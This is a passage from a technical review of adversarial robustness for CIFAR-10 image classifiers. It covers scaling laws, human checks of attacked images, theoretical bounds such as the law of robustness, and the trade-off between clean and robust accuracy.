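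The best-known forecast in the paper is that matching human accuracy would take about 10³⁰ operations, even with unlimited perfect images. That would take 25,000 of the fastest chips then available roughly 3,000 years, and is about 700 million times the computation behind the 73.71% model. The exact figure is very unreliable. The published constants give an accuracy of 88.7% at 10³⁰ operations and never reach the team's estimate of human accuracy, 90.46%, although rounding may account for some of this. The curve is so flat there that going from 88% to 89% takes over a thousand times more computation, so a small error in E changes the forecast enormously. The conclusion that scaling alone can't bring current methods close to 90% is much more reliable, because it holds for any plausible value of E.

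### Can people do better?

A predicted ceiling below 100% could reflect a flaw in the formula, or some of the attacked images could no longer match their labels. To find out, Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled their best model. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 classified the altered versions and rated their confidence as low or high. The three people also classified the originals.

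On average, the people classified about 64% of the altered images correctly, and GPT-4 classified 44%. The team counted an altered image as valid if at least two of the four got it right, or if one person got it right with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network. For example, one altered photograph of a horse looks like a dog. The other invalid images show no clear object.

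The human estimate of 90.46% comes from adding the participants' average number of correct answers, about 1,675, to the 7,371 images that the network classified correctly under attack. The participants never saw those 7,371 images. The calculation assumes they would have classified all of them correctly, so the team treats the result as an upper bound. Each percentage point of error on those images would lower the estimate by 0.74 points, so a 5% error rate would lower it to about 87%.

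Some errors are likely, because people also made mistakes on unaltered images. The team reports that people's accuracy was 25% lower on the altered images than on the originals. If that means percentage points, people got about 11% of the originals wrong. The attack would then account for about 6.6 of the 9.5 points separating people from a perfect score, and the remaining 3 or so would be due to small, difficult photographs.

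Other features of the study make the estimate too high or too low as a measure of human robustness:

- AutoAttack designed the changes to fool the network, not people. An attack designed against human vision might fool them more often.
- The estimate averages three individuals. If a careful observer could identify every valid image, only the 727 invalid ones would be lost, and the ceiling would be 92.7%.
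- All three people belonged to the team running the study. They knew the dataset, and the web page told them that the images were altered.

The close match between the human estimate and the formula's 89.8% is weaker support than it looks, because each figure could easily move by several points. The human estimate depends on three people's answers to attacks on a single network, and the formula's figure depends on an extrapolated loss.

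Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing the invalid images from the benchmark, which raises their model's score from 73.71% to 79.49%. But they looked for invalid images only among those the model got wrong, so removing them could only raise its score. Which images are invalid also depends on the network attacked. Gaziv and colleagues found earlier that attacks on robust networks fool people more often than attacks on ordinary ones. A fair revision would need people to check images from attacks on several networks, whether or not the model classified them correctly.

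The study shows that a limit of 8/255 is large enough to change what people see in some CIFAR-10 images. This complicates a common argument that high robust accuracy must be possible because people have it. Prach and Lampert (2024) make that argument in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, but for much smaller changes, usually with an ℓ2 norm (straight-line length) of at most 36/255. Changing all 3,072 values in an image by 8/255 gives a length about 12 times as great, so people could be reliable under the smaller limit but not the larger.

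Human mistakes also don't rule out a classifier that does better. A network could in principle keep answering "horse" for the altered photograph, as long as no real picture of a dog can be turned into the same image. Prach and Lampert describe an artificial problem in which a perfectly robust classifier exists, but any learning method needs an amount of data that grows exponentially with the number of input values. A ceiling fitted to today's methods may likewise reflect limits on what those methods can learn, even if a more robust classifier is possible.

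### More compute without more images

Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, reached a gloomier conclusion from 320 smaller runs on CIFAR-10. They varied six things:

| Element | Options |
|---|---|
| Loss | Plain adversarial training, TRADES |
| Network | WRN-28-10, WRN-34-10, WRN-34-20, WRN-70-16 |
| Activation function | ReLU, GELU |
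| Attack steps in training | 1, 2, 5, 7, 10 |
| Training | 100 epochs, or 400 with weight averaging |
| Added data | None, or 1 million synthetic images |

These options make 320 combinations, so the team seems to have trained every one. That is closer to a full factorial experiment than Gowal and colleagues' grid of depths and widths, although weight averaging always came with longer training. Debenedetti and colleagues didn't report the interactions as numbers, but they observed that the choice of loss and the use of averaging made a large difference to robust accuracy without synthetic images. With synthetic images, those choices mattered less and network size mattered more. One would expect this if the gains from the loss and averaging overlap with those from added images, while size and images reinforce each other.

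To measure the effect of compute, they divided the runs into 19 ranges of training computation, took the most accurate run in each and fitted

$$\text{accuracy} = 50.86 \times (\text{computation})^{0.01}$$

Ten times the computation multiplies accuracy by 10^0.01, or 1.023, which raises 60% to 61.4%. The paper gives the exponent to only one significant digit, so the gain could be between 0.7 and 2.1 points. Carbon emissions grew almost in proportion to computation, with an exponent of 0.95.

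For the same tenfold increase, the formula of Bartoldson and colleagues predicts about three points, starting from the compute budget of Wang and colleagues. The difference probably comes from the data. Bartoldson and colleagues added new images as the budget grew. Debenedetti and colleagues never used more than 1 million synthetic images, so their extra computation mostly went into larger networks, stronger training attacks and repeated passes over the same images. They also found that accuracy rose faster with compute in the runs that used synthetic images.

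They also had trouble reproducing earlier work. They trained a WRN-70-16 with 1 million synthetic images, following both a published paper and its released code, and reached 59.92% instead of the reported 63.58%. They suggest that such recipes depend on small details of the training setup, but an undetected difference between the two implementations would explain the result equally well. The 3.7-point gap is larger than the gain from most single changes, so a scaling curve measured with one team's code may not apply to another's.

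### Results since 2024

Later models provide a simple test of the Bartoldson formula. The predictions below use the published constants and each model's size, images seen (counting repeats) and FID. They are for the PGD attack, so if the formula is exactly right, they should be about one percentage point higher than the AutoAttack results.

| Network | Images seen | Predicted, PGD | Measured, AutoAttack |
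|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-70-16 | 100 million | 70.5% | 70.69% |
| WRN-94-16 | 500 million | 73.6% | 73.71% |
| ViT-B/2 | 100 million | 69.0% | 71.31% |
| ViT-B/2 | 300 million | 70.8% | 72.52% |
| ViT-L/2 | 100 million | 70.6% | 72.17% |
| ViT-L/2 | 500 million | 73.1% | 74.97% |

The two Wide ResNets are within a quarter of a point of their predictions, which suggests the actual recipes do about a point better than the formula. One likely reason is that the recipes mixed original CIFAR-10 photographs with the synthetic images, while the runs used to fit the formula had only synthetic ones.

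The transformers trained by Wu and colleagues did 1.5 to 2.3 points better than predicted. Some of this lead comes from greater computation, since ViT-B/2 uses about 1.8 times as many operations per parameter as a WRN-70-16. Adjusting for this difference reduces ViT-B/2's lead after the shorter training run from 2.3 points to about 1.5.

Longer training helped the transformers about as much as the formula predicts. ViT-L/2 gained 2.8 points (2.5 predicted) and ViT-B/2 gained 1.2 (1.8 predicted). The ViT-L/2 result is surprising because the longer run showed each synthetic image about eight times, whereas the formula assumes new images. So far, transformers seem to raise the curve without changing its shape much. It is unknown whether they also raise the ceiling, because 75% is still well below it. No later study seems to have fitted the formula to transformers.

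Newer scaling studies mostly concern other settings. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) compared 36 existing vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. On average, attack success rates were 3.2% lower with ten times the data and 13.4% lower with a model ten times larger. Some models trained on carefully selected images were more robust than others trained on far more images. The models also differ in architecture and training objective, so these averages don't isolate the effect of scale.

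On ImageNet's larger images, *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports that a billion-parameter model trained on a billion images reaches 71.0% accuracy under AutoAttack. For language models, *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) finds that the compute needed for adversarial training to reach a fixed level of robustness grows more slowly than model size.

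## Theory: why separate changes help and why their gains overlap

A network can fail under attack because it is too small to represent a robust classifier, because it was trained on too few images to learn one, or because training didn't find good enough parameters. Separating these causes explains much of the pattern in the experiments, where gains from model size and data nearly add up but gains from several remedies for overfitting overlap. This is an explanatory model, not a theorem, and the existing theorems concern problems much simpler than classifying CIFAR-10 images.

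### Three sources of robust error

Let E(f) be the robust error of a classifier f, the share of images on which an attacker can make it fail. Four classifiers are needed: the most robust one possible (f\*), the most robust network of the chosen architecture (f_arch), the network of that architecture with the lowest robust loss on the training images (f_train), and the network that training actually returns (f_final). Then

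$$E(f_{\text{final}})=E(f^*)+\underbrace{E(f_{\text{arch}})-E(f^*)}_{\text{representation}}+\underbrace{E(f_{\text{train}})-E(f_{\text{arch}})}_{\text{limited data}}+\underbrace{E(f_{\text{final}})-E(f_{\text{train}})}_{\text{optimization}}$$

The equation always holds, because the middle terms cancel. The uncertain part is which change reduces which term, since nobody can find f_arch or f_train for a real network. A plausible assignment is:

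| Source of error | Changes that probably reduce it |
|---|---|
| Representation | More depth or width, a transformer |
| Limited data | Real or synthetic images, CutMix, early stopping, weight averaging, weight perturbation, label smoothing |
| Optimization | More attack steps, a better learning rate or batch size, SiLU |

These labels are rough, as early stopping shows. A network stopped early fits its training images worse than f_train but resists attacks better on new images, so its optimization term is negative. Early stopping belongs with limited data because it compensates for that problem. TRADES doesn't fit neatly into any row because it changes the training objective.

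Suppose limited data accounts for 20 points of a network's robust error, and limits on what the network can represent account for another 10. If extra training images remove 8 of the 20 points and a larger network removes 3 of the 10, the two changes together reduce the error by 11 points. Now suppose weight averaging removes a fifth of the error from limited data. It removes 4 points when used alone but only 2.4 when added to the extra images, because only 12 points of that error remain. If weight averaging corrects only errors that the extra images also correct, adding it to them gives no further gain.

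When two changes each remove a fixed share of the same error, and that error amounts to P points, gains of a and b combine to

$$a+b-\frac{ab}{P}$$

On a WRN-70-16, CutMix alone gained 2.93 points, synthetic images alone gained 6.44, and the two together gained 7.06, so their gains overlapped by 2.3 points. That overlap would make P only 8.2 points. But the same network later gained 13.6 points over its baseline with more and better images and longer training. If most of that gain came from the data, P must be larger, and the overlap should have been about 1.4 points. The two changes therefore seem to fix many of the same errors, although the difference between the measured and expected overlap is only about twice the noise.

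The terms also depend on one another. A larger network can fit more of the peculiarities of a small dataset, and longer training can reduce the optimization error while making overfitting worse. That would explain why doubling the number of epochs hurts with CIFAR-10 alone but helps with extra images. The three-part account does not predict that CutMix and weight averaging reinforce each other by four points.

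### Why robust learning needs more examples

The best-developed theory concerns the limited-data term. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied a problem in which an example x is a list of d numbers with a label y of +1 or −1:

$$x = y\,\theta^* + \sigma g$$

The vector θ\* is the mean of the +1 class, and g is Gaussian noise. Entries of θ\* are typically about 1 in size, while the noise σ is of order d^(1/4), where d is the number of inputs. With 100 million inputs, as in a 33-megapixel colour photograph, the noise in each input is about 100 times the signal. A classifier can therefore learn almost nothing about the class from a single input, but it can identify the class by combining all of them.

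A simple learner averages the products y·x over its n training examples to get a weight vector w, then classifies a new example by the sign of w·x. With a single training example, w is mostly noise, but the errors in its entries have random signs and largely cancel when the learner scores a new example.

An attacker can prevent this cancellation by shifting every input by ε against the sign of the matching weight. That lowers the score by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, and noise of either sign increases this sum. Each weight has noise of about σ/√n, so the attack lowers the score by roughly 0.8εdσ/√n, while the signal contributes about d. The signal exceeds this loss only if n is larger than about 0.64ε²σ², which is of order ε²√d.

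Schmidt and colleagues proved that no algorithm can do much better. With fewer than about ε²√d / log d examples, robust error stays near 50%, which is what a classifier gets by ignoring the input. Carmon and colleagues restated the results with explicit constants. For d = 100 million and ε = 0.4, and provided that ε²√d exceeds a constant they leave unspecified, these give:

| Training data | Average error |
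|---|---|
| 1 labelled example | Clean error at most 33% |
| Up to 10 labelled examples | Robust error about 50% with any algorithm |
| 6,400 labelled examples | Robust error at most 0.1% |
| 1 labelled and 460,800 unlabelled examples | Robust error at most 0.1% |

The last row is Carmon and colleagues' own theorem. A classifier trained on one labelled example guesses the labels of the rest, and the learner averages again using those guesses. Up to a third of the guesses may be wrong, which shortens the signal in the average without changing its direction, while the noise shrinks as examples accumulate. The method needs 72 times as many examples as the labelled version, but almost all of them can be unlabelled.

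Uesato and colleagues proved a similar result at the same time, and *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (2019) also found that unlabelled data makes robust learning almost as easy as ordinary learning in a Gaussian model. Carmon and colleagues' method needs more unlabelled data when some of it is irrelevant. If only half of the unlabelled examples belong to one of the two classes, the method needs twice as many relevant examples, and so four times as many in total. This is consistent with the loss of accuracy that Uesato and colleagues saw when they added poorly matched photographs.

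At CIFAR-10's 3,072 input dimensions, the same lower bound is 0.14 of an example, so it rules out nothing. The theorem shows how the need for data grows with dimension, but not how many images CIFAR-10 requires. For that, Schmidt and colleagues rely on experimental evidence. Their adversarially trained Wide ResNet fitted the training images almost perfectly under attack but had 47% robust accuracy on test images, about 50 points lower.

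In the Gaussian model, the lower bound covers every algorithm that starts from n examples, so training an image generator on those examples first can't get around it. On CIFAR-10, however, synthetic images from generators trained on the same 50,000 images raised robust accuracy by more than ten points. At least part of the error attributed to CIFAR-10's small size must therefore come from the learning method.

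Schmidt and colleagues also studied a variant of the model that supports this reading, in which inputs are all +1 or −1. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust, but a classifier that first rounds each input back to +1 or −1 needs only one example, because rounding undoes any change smaller than 1. Adding a similar thresholding layer greatly reduced the number of images needed on MNIST, a set of nearly black-and-white handwritten digits, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. The right architecture can reduce the need for data, so the first two rows of the table of error sources are not fully separate.

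### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a result about model size. It uses the Lipschitz constant of a function, Lip(f), which is the largest change in its output per unit of change in its input. A small constant means that small changes to an image can't move the output far. For a model with p parameters that fits n noisy examples with d inputs each,

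$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\;\gtrsim\;\frac{\Delta}{s}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

Here s² is the noise in the labels, the part of their variance that the inputs can't predict, and Δ is how far the training error lies below s². The symbol ≳ means "at least, up to constants and logarithms." Fitting n examples takes about n parameters, but fitting them with a constant Lip(f) takes about nd parameters.

The argument is easiest to follow with random labels of +1 and −1. Bubeck and Sellke assume isoperimetry, which means that any smooth function of the inputs stays close to its average on nearly all inputs. The chance that one fixed function with Lipschitz constant L fits n random labels is then at most about e^(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly e^p meaningfully different functions, so one of these functions is likely to fit only if p is at least about nd/L². Solving for L gives the law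 that L must be at least about √(nd/p).

For CIFAR-10's training set, nd is 153.6 million. The square root is 2.1 for a WRN-28-10 with 36 million parameters and 0.76 for a WRN-70-16 with 267 million. Because the bound has hidden constants, only the ratio between these two values is meaningful. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, 2026) gives a version of the bound with every constant explicit, though not optimized. With one output, an isoperimetry constant of 1 and the most favourable values for everything else, it requires the WRN-28-10's Lipschitz constant to be at least 0.002, which is too low to restrict the network in practice.

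The law is a lower bound, so a network can have plenty of parameters and still not be robust. Peter cites work by Bombari and colleagues in which one type of model was not robust at any size. The law also concerns the steepest change in a network's output anywhere, measured by straight-line distance between inputs. The CIFAR-10 test changes each colour value separately and covers only inputs near test images.

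The law also applies only to models that fit the training labels closely enough to fit their noise. If a WRN-28-10 fitted 20 million synthetic images that closely, the square root would rise from 2.1 to 41. But training on 20 million images makes this network far more robust, presumably because it no longer fits every label. Bubeck and Sellke point out that early stopping can avoid the law's conclusion in the same way.

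The factor of d also requires isoperimetry. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops this assumption, and according to Peter, the bound then weakens to about √(n/p) for models with moderately sized weights. Bubeck and Sellke argue that real images may behave as if they had far fewer dimensions than pixels. With an effective dimension of 15 to 150, their law suggests 1 to 10 million parameters for MNIST. The observed robust accuracy jumped at about 200,000 parameters and kept rising up to 3 million. They call this comparison highly speculative.

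For combined recipes, the law most clearly predicts that larger networks should help more when there are more examples to fit. The leaderboard shows this pattern, but in Gowal and colleagues' controlled grid of experiments, the gain from size was nearly the same with and without extra images.

### Do the remedies all act on overfitting?

Researchers often explain weight averaging, weight perturbation, label smoothing and extra data as remedies for robust overfitting. If this explanation is right, the first three should help less when a network has plenty of training images. Early stopping, the most direct remedy, fits this prediction well, as its nine-point gain disappears with 500,000 synthetic images. Weight averaging loses about half its gain when training includes extra photographs. TRADES, which isn't mainly a remedy for overfitting, keeps nearly all of its gain.

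Label smoothing gained about half a point with or without extra photographs, so its gain doesn't seem to overlap with the gain from extra data, but half a point is too close to the noise to be strong evidence either way. The only evidence that the gains from weight perturbation and extra images overlap is a loose leaderboard comparison.

Averaging and extra images must do more than prevent the late decline in robust accuracy, because they also raise its peak. Huang and colleagues describe synthetic images as arguably the most effective remedy for robust overfitting so far, but their measurements suggest another problem. Adversarial training brought a network's representations of clean and attacked images closer together, but made its representations of different images less varied. A method could improve robustness by restoring some of that variety, even if it didn't reduce overfitting.

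### Flat solutions and their critics

The usual explanation for averaging and weight perturbation is that both lead to a flatter region of the loss. The loss on new images differs slightly from the loss on training images, so its minimum is in a slightly different place. If the two minima are a distance r apart and the curvature is h, the extra loss on new images is about ½hr². At a distance of 0.1, a curvature of 2 adds about 0.01 to the loss, and a curvature of 200 adds about 1.

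The best evidence in the experiments described so far is the large gain from weight perturbation, which trains for flatness directly. S2O, the penalty on correlated weights, helped TRADES on a WRN-34-10 but did not help TRADES with weight perturbation, as one would expect if S2O and weight perturbation reduce the same error.

Flatness is hard to define because it depends on how a network's parameters are scaled. For example, a network with output w₂·max(0, w₁x) gives the same outputs, and so is equally robust, whether both weights are 1 or w₁ is 10 and w₂ is 0.1. But at x = 1, raising w₂ by 0.01 changes the output by 0.01 in the first case and by 0.1 in the second. A measure of flatness has to correct for such rescaling before it can explain why one network is more robust than another.

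The same methods also have other effects. Perturbing the weights makes individual training images harder to memorize, which could reduce overfitting even if flatness were irrelevant. Rebuffi and colleagues explained averaging as a way to combine several models that make different mistakes, which takes little extra computation. Flatter also isn't always better, since large weight perturbations lowered even the best accuracy a network reached. It would be useful to train networks with and without weight perturbation on increasing numbers of synthetic images, recording a scale-corrected measure of flatness each time. If the perturbed networks remained flatter while their gain in accuracy disappeared, flatness alone couldn't explain the gain.

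### Exponential misalignment

A recent theory puts the main cause of adversarial examples elsewhere. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, examined all the inputs that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence, which they call the class's perceptual manifold. To sample it, they started from random noise and adjusted the pixels until the network was confident enough. They then estimated how many dimensions the samples occupy from the variances λ along their principal directions:

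$$d_{\text{PR}}=\frac{\left(\sum_j\lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2}$$

If the samples vary equally in ten directions and not in the others, this measure gives 10. It gives about 10 for real CIFAR-10 photographs of one class, and about 3,060 out of 3,072 for an ordinary WRN-28-10. Salvatore and colleagues argue that a set with so many dimensions fills most of the input space, so every image lies close to every class. Across 18 networks, the number of dimensions tended to be lower when robust accuracy was higher, and it was about 250 for the most robust network. They conclude that solving adversarial examples requires bringing this number close to that of natural images.

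The dimension fell from 3,060 to 250, which closes more than 90% of the gap to natural images, even though none of the networks had been trained to reduce it. If dimension is the main cause, this suggests that the ordinary changes to loss, size and data behind a decade of gradual gains have already been reducing it.

The theory's own toy model also implies that the remaining gap matters little. It treats the manifold as a d-dimensional ellipsoid in a D-dimensional space. Unless d is large, the average squared distance from a random point to the manifold is about (D − d)/6. That is 470 when d is 250 and 510 when d is 10, so closing the gap would increase the distance itself by only about 4%. A change of 8/255 to every colour value has a squared length of only 3, so typical squared distances in the hundreds can't explain why attacks within that limit still succeed on about a quarter of test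 images.

The way the manifold is measured weakens the link further. Multiplying a network's raw scores by 10 doesn't change its predictions or adversarial examples, but it pushes many more inputs above 90% confidence, so the manifold can change while robustness doesn't. Confidence also differs between these networks. On test images they classify correctly, robust networks are typically 60–70% confident, while ordinary ones are often above 95%.

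The search also starts from noise. An ordinary network becomes confident after very small adjustments, so its samples are still almost pure noise, which has nearly the full number of dimensions. Salvatore and colleagues present the dimension count and the distance to the manifold as two confirmed predictions, but they are therefore not independent evidence. Training a network to reduce the dimension, then testing it with AutoAttack, would show whether the correlation is causal.

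### When overfitting does no harm

Overfitting doesn't always hurt robustness. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) proved that a simplified transformer can fit its training examples almost perfectly under attack and still be robust on new ones. In the proof, each example consists of a few patches, one containing a signal μ that depends on the class and the others containing only Gaussian noise. The network has a single attention layer followed by a fixed linear layer.

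The outcome depends on the number of examples N, the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) and the attack limit τ on each patch, measured against the signal's strength ‖μ‖:

| Attack limit | Result |
|---|---|
| Well below ‖μ‖ | Attention learns to find the signal, and overfitting is harmless if N × SNR² is large enough |
| Moderately below ‖μ‖ | Attention stays uniform, and the network needs a larger N × SNR² and longer training |
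| ‖μ‖ or more | Every classifier has a robust error of at least 25% |

In the first two cases, robust test error is at most

$$\exp\!\Big(-C\,d\,\mathrm{SNR}^2\,(1-\tau/\|\mu\|)^2\Big)$$

for a constant C. If C·d·SNR² is 10, the bound is 0.03% when τ is a tenth of the signal and 8% when it is half.

The theorem requires the dimension of each patch to be much larger than N². CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so N² is 2.5 billion, but each patch in Wu and colleagues' transformers contains 12 numbers. Overfitting also didn't look harmless in those transformers, since ViT-B/2 was about 17 points less accurate under PGD without synthetic images than with the best share of them. Zhang and colleagues found the predicted pattern in experiments, but only with either at most 25 artificial training examples or up to 10,000 CIFAR-10 images with added noise and a very weak attack.

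The condition on N × SNR² still suggests that more images can make up for worse ones, since halving the signal-to-noise ratio requires four times as many examples. Something similar happened with the diffusion images of Wang and colleagues. A million poor images raised a WRN-28-10's robust accuracy to 57.78%, about what one would expect from 80,000 good ones. But accuracy rose gradually as they added images, with no sign of the sharp threshold in the theorem.

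## What robustness costs in accuracy and compute

Adversarial training usually makes a network less accurate on unaltered images. In 2018 the drop was about eight percentage points on CIFAR-10. It has since shrunk because larger networks and more and better training images, the changes that improved robust accuracy most, also raised accuracy on unaltered images. Training now takes far more compute than it did in 2018.

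### Clean accuracy since 2018

The table sets clean accuracy beside accuracy under AutoAttack. The ordinary network in the first row comes from RobustBench.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Under AutoAttack | Share of correct images that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary WRN-28-10 | 94.78% | 0.00% | 0% |
| Mądry and colleagues, WRN-34-10 | 87.14% | 44.04% | 50.5% |
| Gowal and colleagues, WRN-70-16, CIFAR-10 alone | 85.29% | 57.20% | 67.1% |
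| Gowal and colleagues, WRN-70-16, extra photographs | 91.10% | 65.88% | 72.3% |
| Wang and colleagues, WRN-70-16 | 93.25% | 70.69% | 75.8% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, WRN-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 78.7% |
| Wu and colleagues, ViT-L/2 | 95.76% | 74.97% | 78.3% |

An image counts toward robust accuracy only if the model classifies both the unaltered and attacked versions correctly. Robust accuracy is therefore clean accuracy multiplied by the share of correctly classified images that the model still classifies correctly under attack. That share, shown in the last column, is no higher for the transformer of Wu and colleagues than for the Wide ResNet of Bartoldson and colleagues. The transformer's 1.26-point lead in robust accuracy comes from classifying more unaltered images correctly.

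Clean accuracy fell by about two points between the second and third rows, while robust accuracy rose by 13. The loss in clean accuracy was avoidable, since a WRN-34-10 from 2022, trained with a new augmentation method and no added images, has 88.71% clean and 57.81% robust accuracy on RobustBench. Both figures are higher than those for the network of Mądry and colleagues, which has the same architecture. The most robust WRN-34-10 trained without added images has 58.04% robust accuracy, but its clean accuracy is 85.32%, 3.4 points lower than the 2022 model's. The difference in robust accuracy between these two models is small enough to be noise, but a ranking by robust accuracy alone puts the one with lower clean accuracy first.

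The transformer's 95.76% clean accuracy is higher than the ordinary WRN-28-10's 94.78%, but the transformer is much larger and was trained with synthetic images, so this doesn't show that robustness no longer lowers accuracy. Comparisons between networks trained on the same images are fairer. On CIFAR-10 alone, the adversarially trained WRN-28-10 of Gowal and colleagues has 84.85% clean accuracy, 9.9 points below the ordinary one. Adding 500,000 photographs narrows the gap to about 5.5 points. The adversarially trained network then has 90.93%, and an ordinary network that Carmon and colleagues trained on the same photographs has 96.4%.

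Wu and colleagues don't report results for an ordinary ViT-L/2 trained on the same 50 million synthetic images, so it is unknown how much clean accuracy their model loses by being trained for robustness. Bartoldson and colleagues put the clean accuracy of the best ordinary models at about 100%, roughly four points higher than that model's. Some of that gap probably isn't due to robustness, since the best ordinary models are usually pretrained on much larger image collections.

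### Changes that trade one accuracy for the other

Gowal and colleagues tested changes one at a time, and their results show which ones reduce accuracy. Each cell gives the change in clean accuracy, then the change in robust accuracy, in percentage points.

| Change to the WRN-28-10 baseline | CIFAR-10 alone | With extra photographs |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES instead of plain adversarial training | −2.11 / +1.11 | −2.57 / +1.04 |
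| Training limit of 9.6/255 instead of 8/255 | −1.25 / +1.01 | −1.54 / +0.36 |
| Ten attack steps instead of four | −3.13 / +2.89 | −0.87 / +2.92 |
| SiLU instead of ReLU | +0.75 / +0.60 | +0.10 / +1.13 |
| WRN-46-20 instead of WRN-28-10 | +2.37 / +2.44 | +1.15 / +2.73 |
| Adding 500,000 photographs | +6.08 / +7.61 | |

The top three changes make training emphasize robustness more, and each lowers clean accuracy. A larger network and more images raise both clean and robust accuracy, and SiLU seems to raise both by a smaller amount.

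Without the extra photographs, clean accuracy varied by ±1.20 points over ten runs of the baseline, compared with ±0.23 for robust accuracy. Early stopping may be the reason, because it keeps the checkpoint with the best robust accuracy, regardless of clean accuracy. The 2.11-point drop in clean accuracy with TRADES on CIFAR-10 alone could therefore be partly chance. With the photographs, clean accuracy varied by only ±0.25 points, so the 2.57-point drop there is too large to be chance.

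Some changes raise clean accuracy but reduce robustness. When Gowal and colleagues generated the attacks for plain adversarial training by maximising the Kullback–Leibler divergence instead of the cross-entropy, clean accuracy rose by 3.4 points and robust accuracy fell by 2.3.

The quality of added images also affects clean accuracy. A WRN-70-16 trained with 100 million images from the older diffusion model had almost the same robust accuracy as one trained with the extra photographs (66.10% against 65.87%), but lower clean accuracy (88.74% against 91.10%). With Wang and colleagues' better generator, the same network reached 93.25% clean and 70.69% robust accuracy. Image quality, as measured by FID, seems to matter about as much for clean accuracy as for robust accuracy.

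### Turning up the TRADES penalty

The weight β of the TRADES penalty on changed predictions is the most direct control over the balance. Wu and colleagues trained a ViT-B/2 at five values:

| β | Clean accuracy | Under AutoAttack | Share of correct images that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95.21% | 71.22% | 74.8% |
| 3 | 94.35% | 71.31% | 75.6% |
| 4 | 94.07% | 71.06% | 75.5% |
| 5 | 93.39% | 70.98% | 76.0% |
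| 6 | 93.07% | 70.69% | 76.0% |

Raising β from 2 to 6 increases stability, the share of correctly classified images that remain correct under attack, from 74.8% to 76.0%, as intended. But clean accuracy falls by 2.1 points over the same range, and robust accuracy is the product of the two. Between 2 and 3, the gain in stability slightly outweighs the loss of clean accuracy. Above 3 it doesn't, so both clean and robust accuracy fall.

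Only the step from β = 2 to β = 3 looks like a trade-off. It raises robust accuracy by 0.09 points, which is well within the noise, and lowers clean accuracy by 0.86 points. β = 2 is therefore the better choice for anyone who cares about accuracy on unaltered images. The sweep didn't test values below 2, so it doesn't show how low β can go before robust accuracy clearly drops.

The best value also depends on the network. Wang and colleagues found that 5 worked best for Wide ResNets, according to Wu and colleagues. A team that used 5 for the transformer would have lost about a point of clean accuracy and might have attributed the loss to robustness.

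### Is the trade-off unavoidable?

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a problem in which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust, however much data it has. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal chance, and the inputs are

$$x_1=\begin{cases}y & \text{with probability } p\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p\end{cases}\qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim\mathcal{N}(\eta y,\,1)$$

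One input is a strong but imperfect clue to the label. Each of the other d inputs is almost pure noise, shifted slightly by η towards the label, but their average is a better clue than the strong input. With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, that average has a mean of 0.03 in the direction of the label and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time. An attacker who moves every input by 2η, or 0.06, away from the label shifts the mean to 0.03 on the wrong side, which makes the sign wrong 99.9% of the time. The same attack can't reverse the sign of the strong input, because its value is +1 or −1.

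Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

Suppose the strong clue is right in 95% of examples (p = 95%) and the classifier is right on 99% of clean examples. The strong clue is wrong in the other 5%. Since the classifier errs on only 1% of all examples, it must label at least four fifths of that 5% correctly, which it does by following the weak inputs. Now an attacker takes an example with a correct strong clue and reverses its weak inputs. The result looks exactly like an example with the opposite label and a wrong strong clue, so the classifier labels at most a fifth of these attacked examples correctly. A fifth of 95% is 19%, and the remaining examples can't raise the total accuracy under attack above that.

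The bound on robust accuracy loosens quickly as clean accuracy falls. It is 76% at 96% clean accuracy, and at 95% a classifier that uses only the strong clue has 95% accuracy with or without an attack. The example therefore concerns the last few points of clean accuracy. It can't explain a drop from about 95% to 87%, which later models recovered. It might still describe the remaining gap of about four points between the transformer and the best ordinary models. If p is 95%, the bound on the transformer's robust accuracy is 80.6%, which is higher than its actual robust accuracy, but nobody can measure p for photographs.

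Tsipras and colleagues also varied the size of the training set. Adversarial training improved clean accuracy when there were few examples, mostly on handwritten digits, and reduced it when there were many. With the 500,000 extra photographs, the loss of clean accuracy nearly halved, although it should have grown if that trend had continued.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, objected that real classes don't overlap as the constructed ones do. They measured how far each CIFAR-10 image is from the nearest training image with a different label, taking distance as the largest difference in any colour value. On the 0–255 scale, the smallest distance was 54 between training images and 56 between a test image and a training image. An attacker can change each colour value by at most 8, which is too little to make any two of these images with different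 labels look the same.

They then proved that if classes are at least 2r apart, a perfectly accurate classifier exists that also withstands every change up to r. This classifier measures the distance from an image to each class and picks the nearest. An unaltered image is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from the others. Moving it by r leaves it at most r from its own class and at least r from the rest. If classes are 54 apart and an attack moves an image by 8, the image is at most 8 from its own class and at least 46 from any other.

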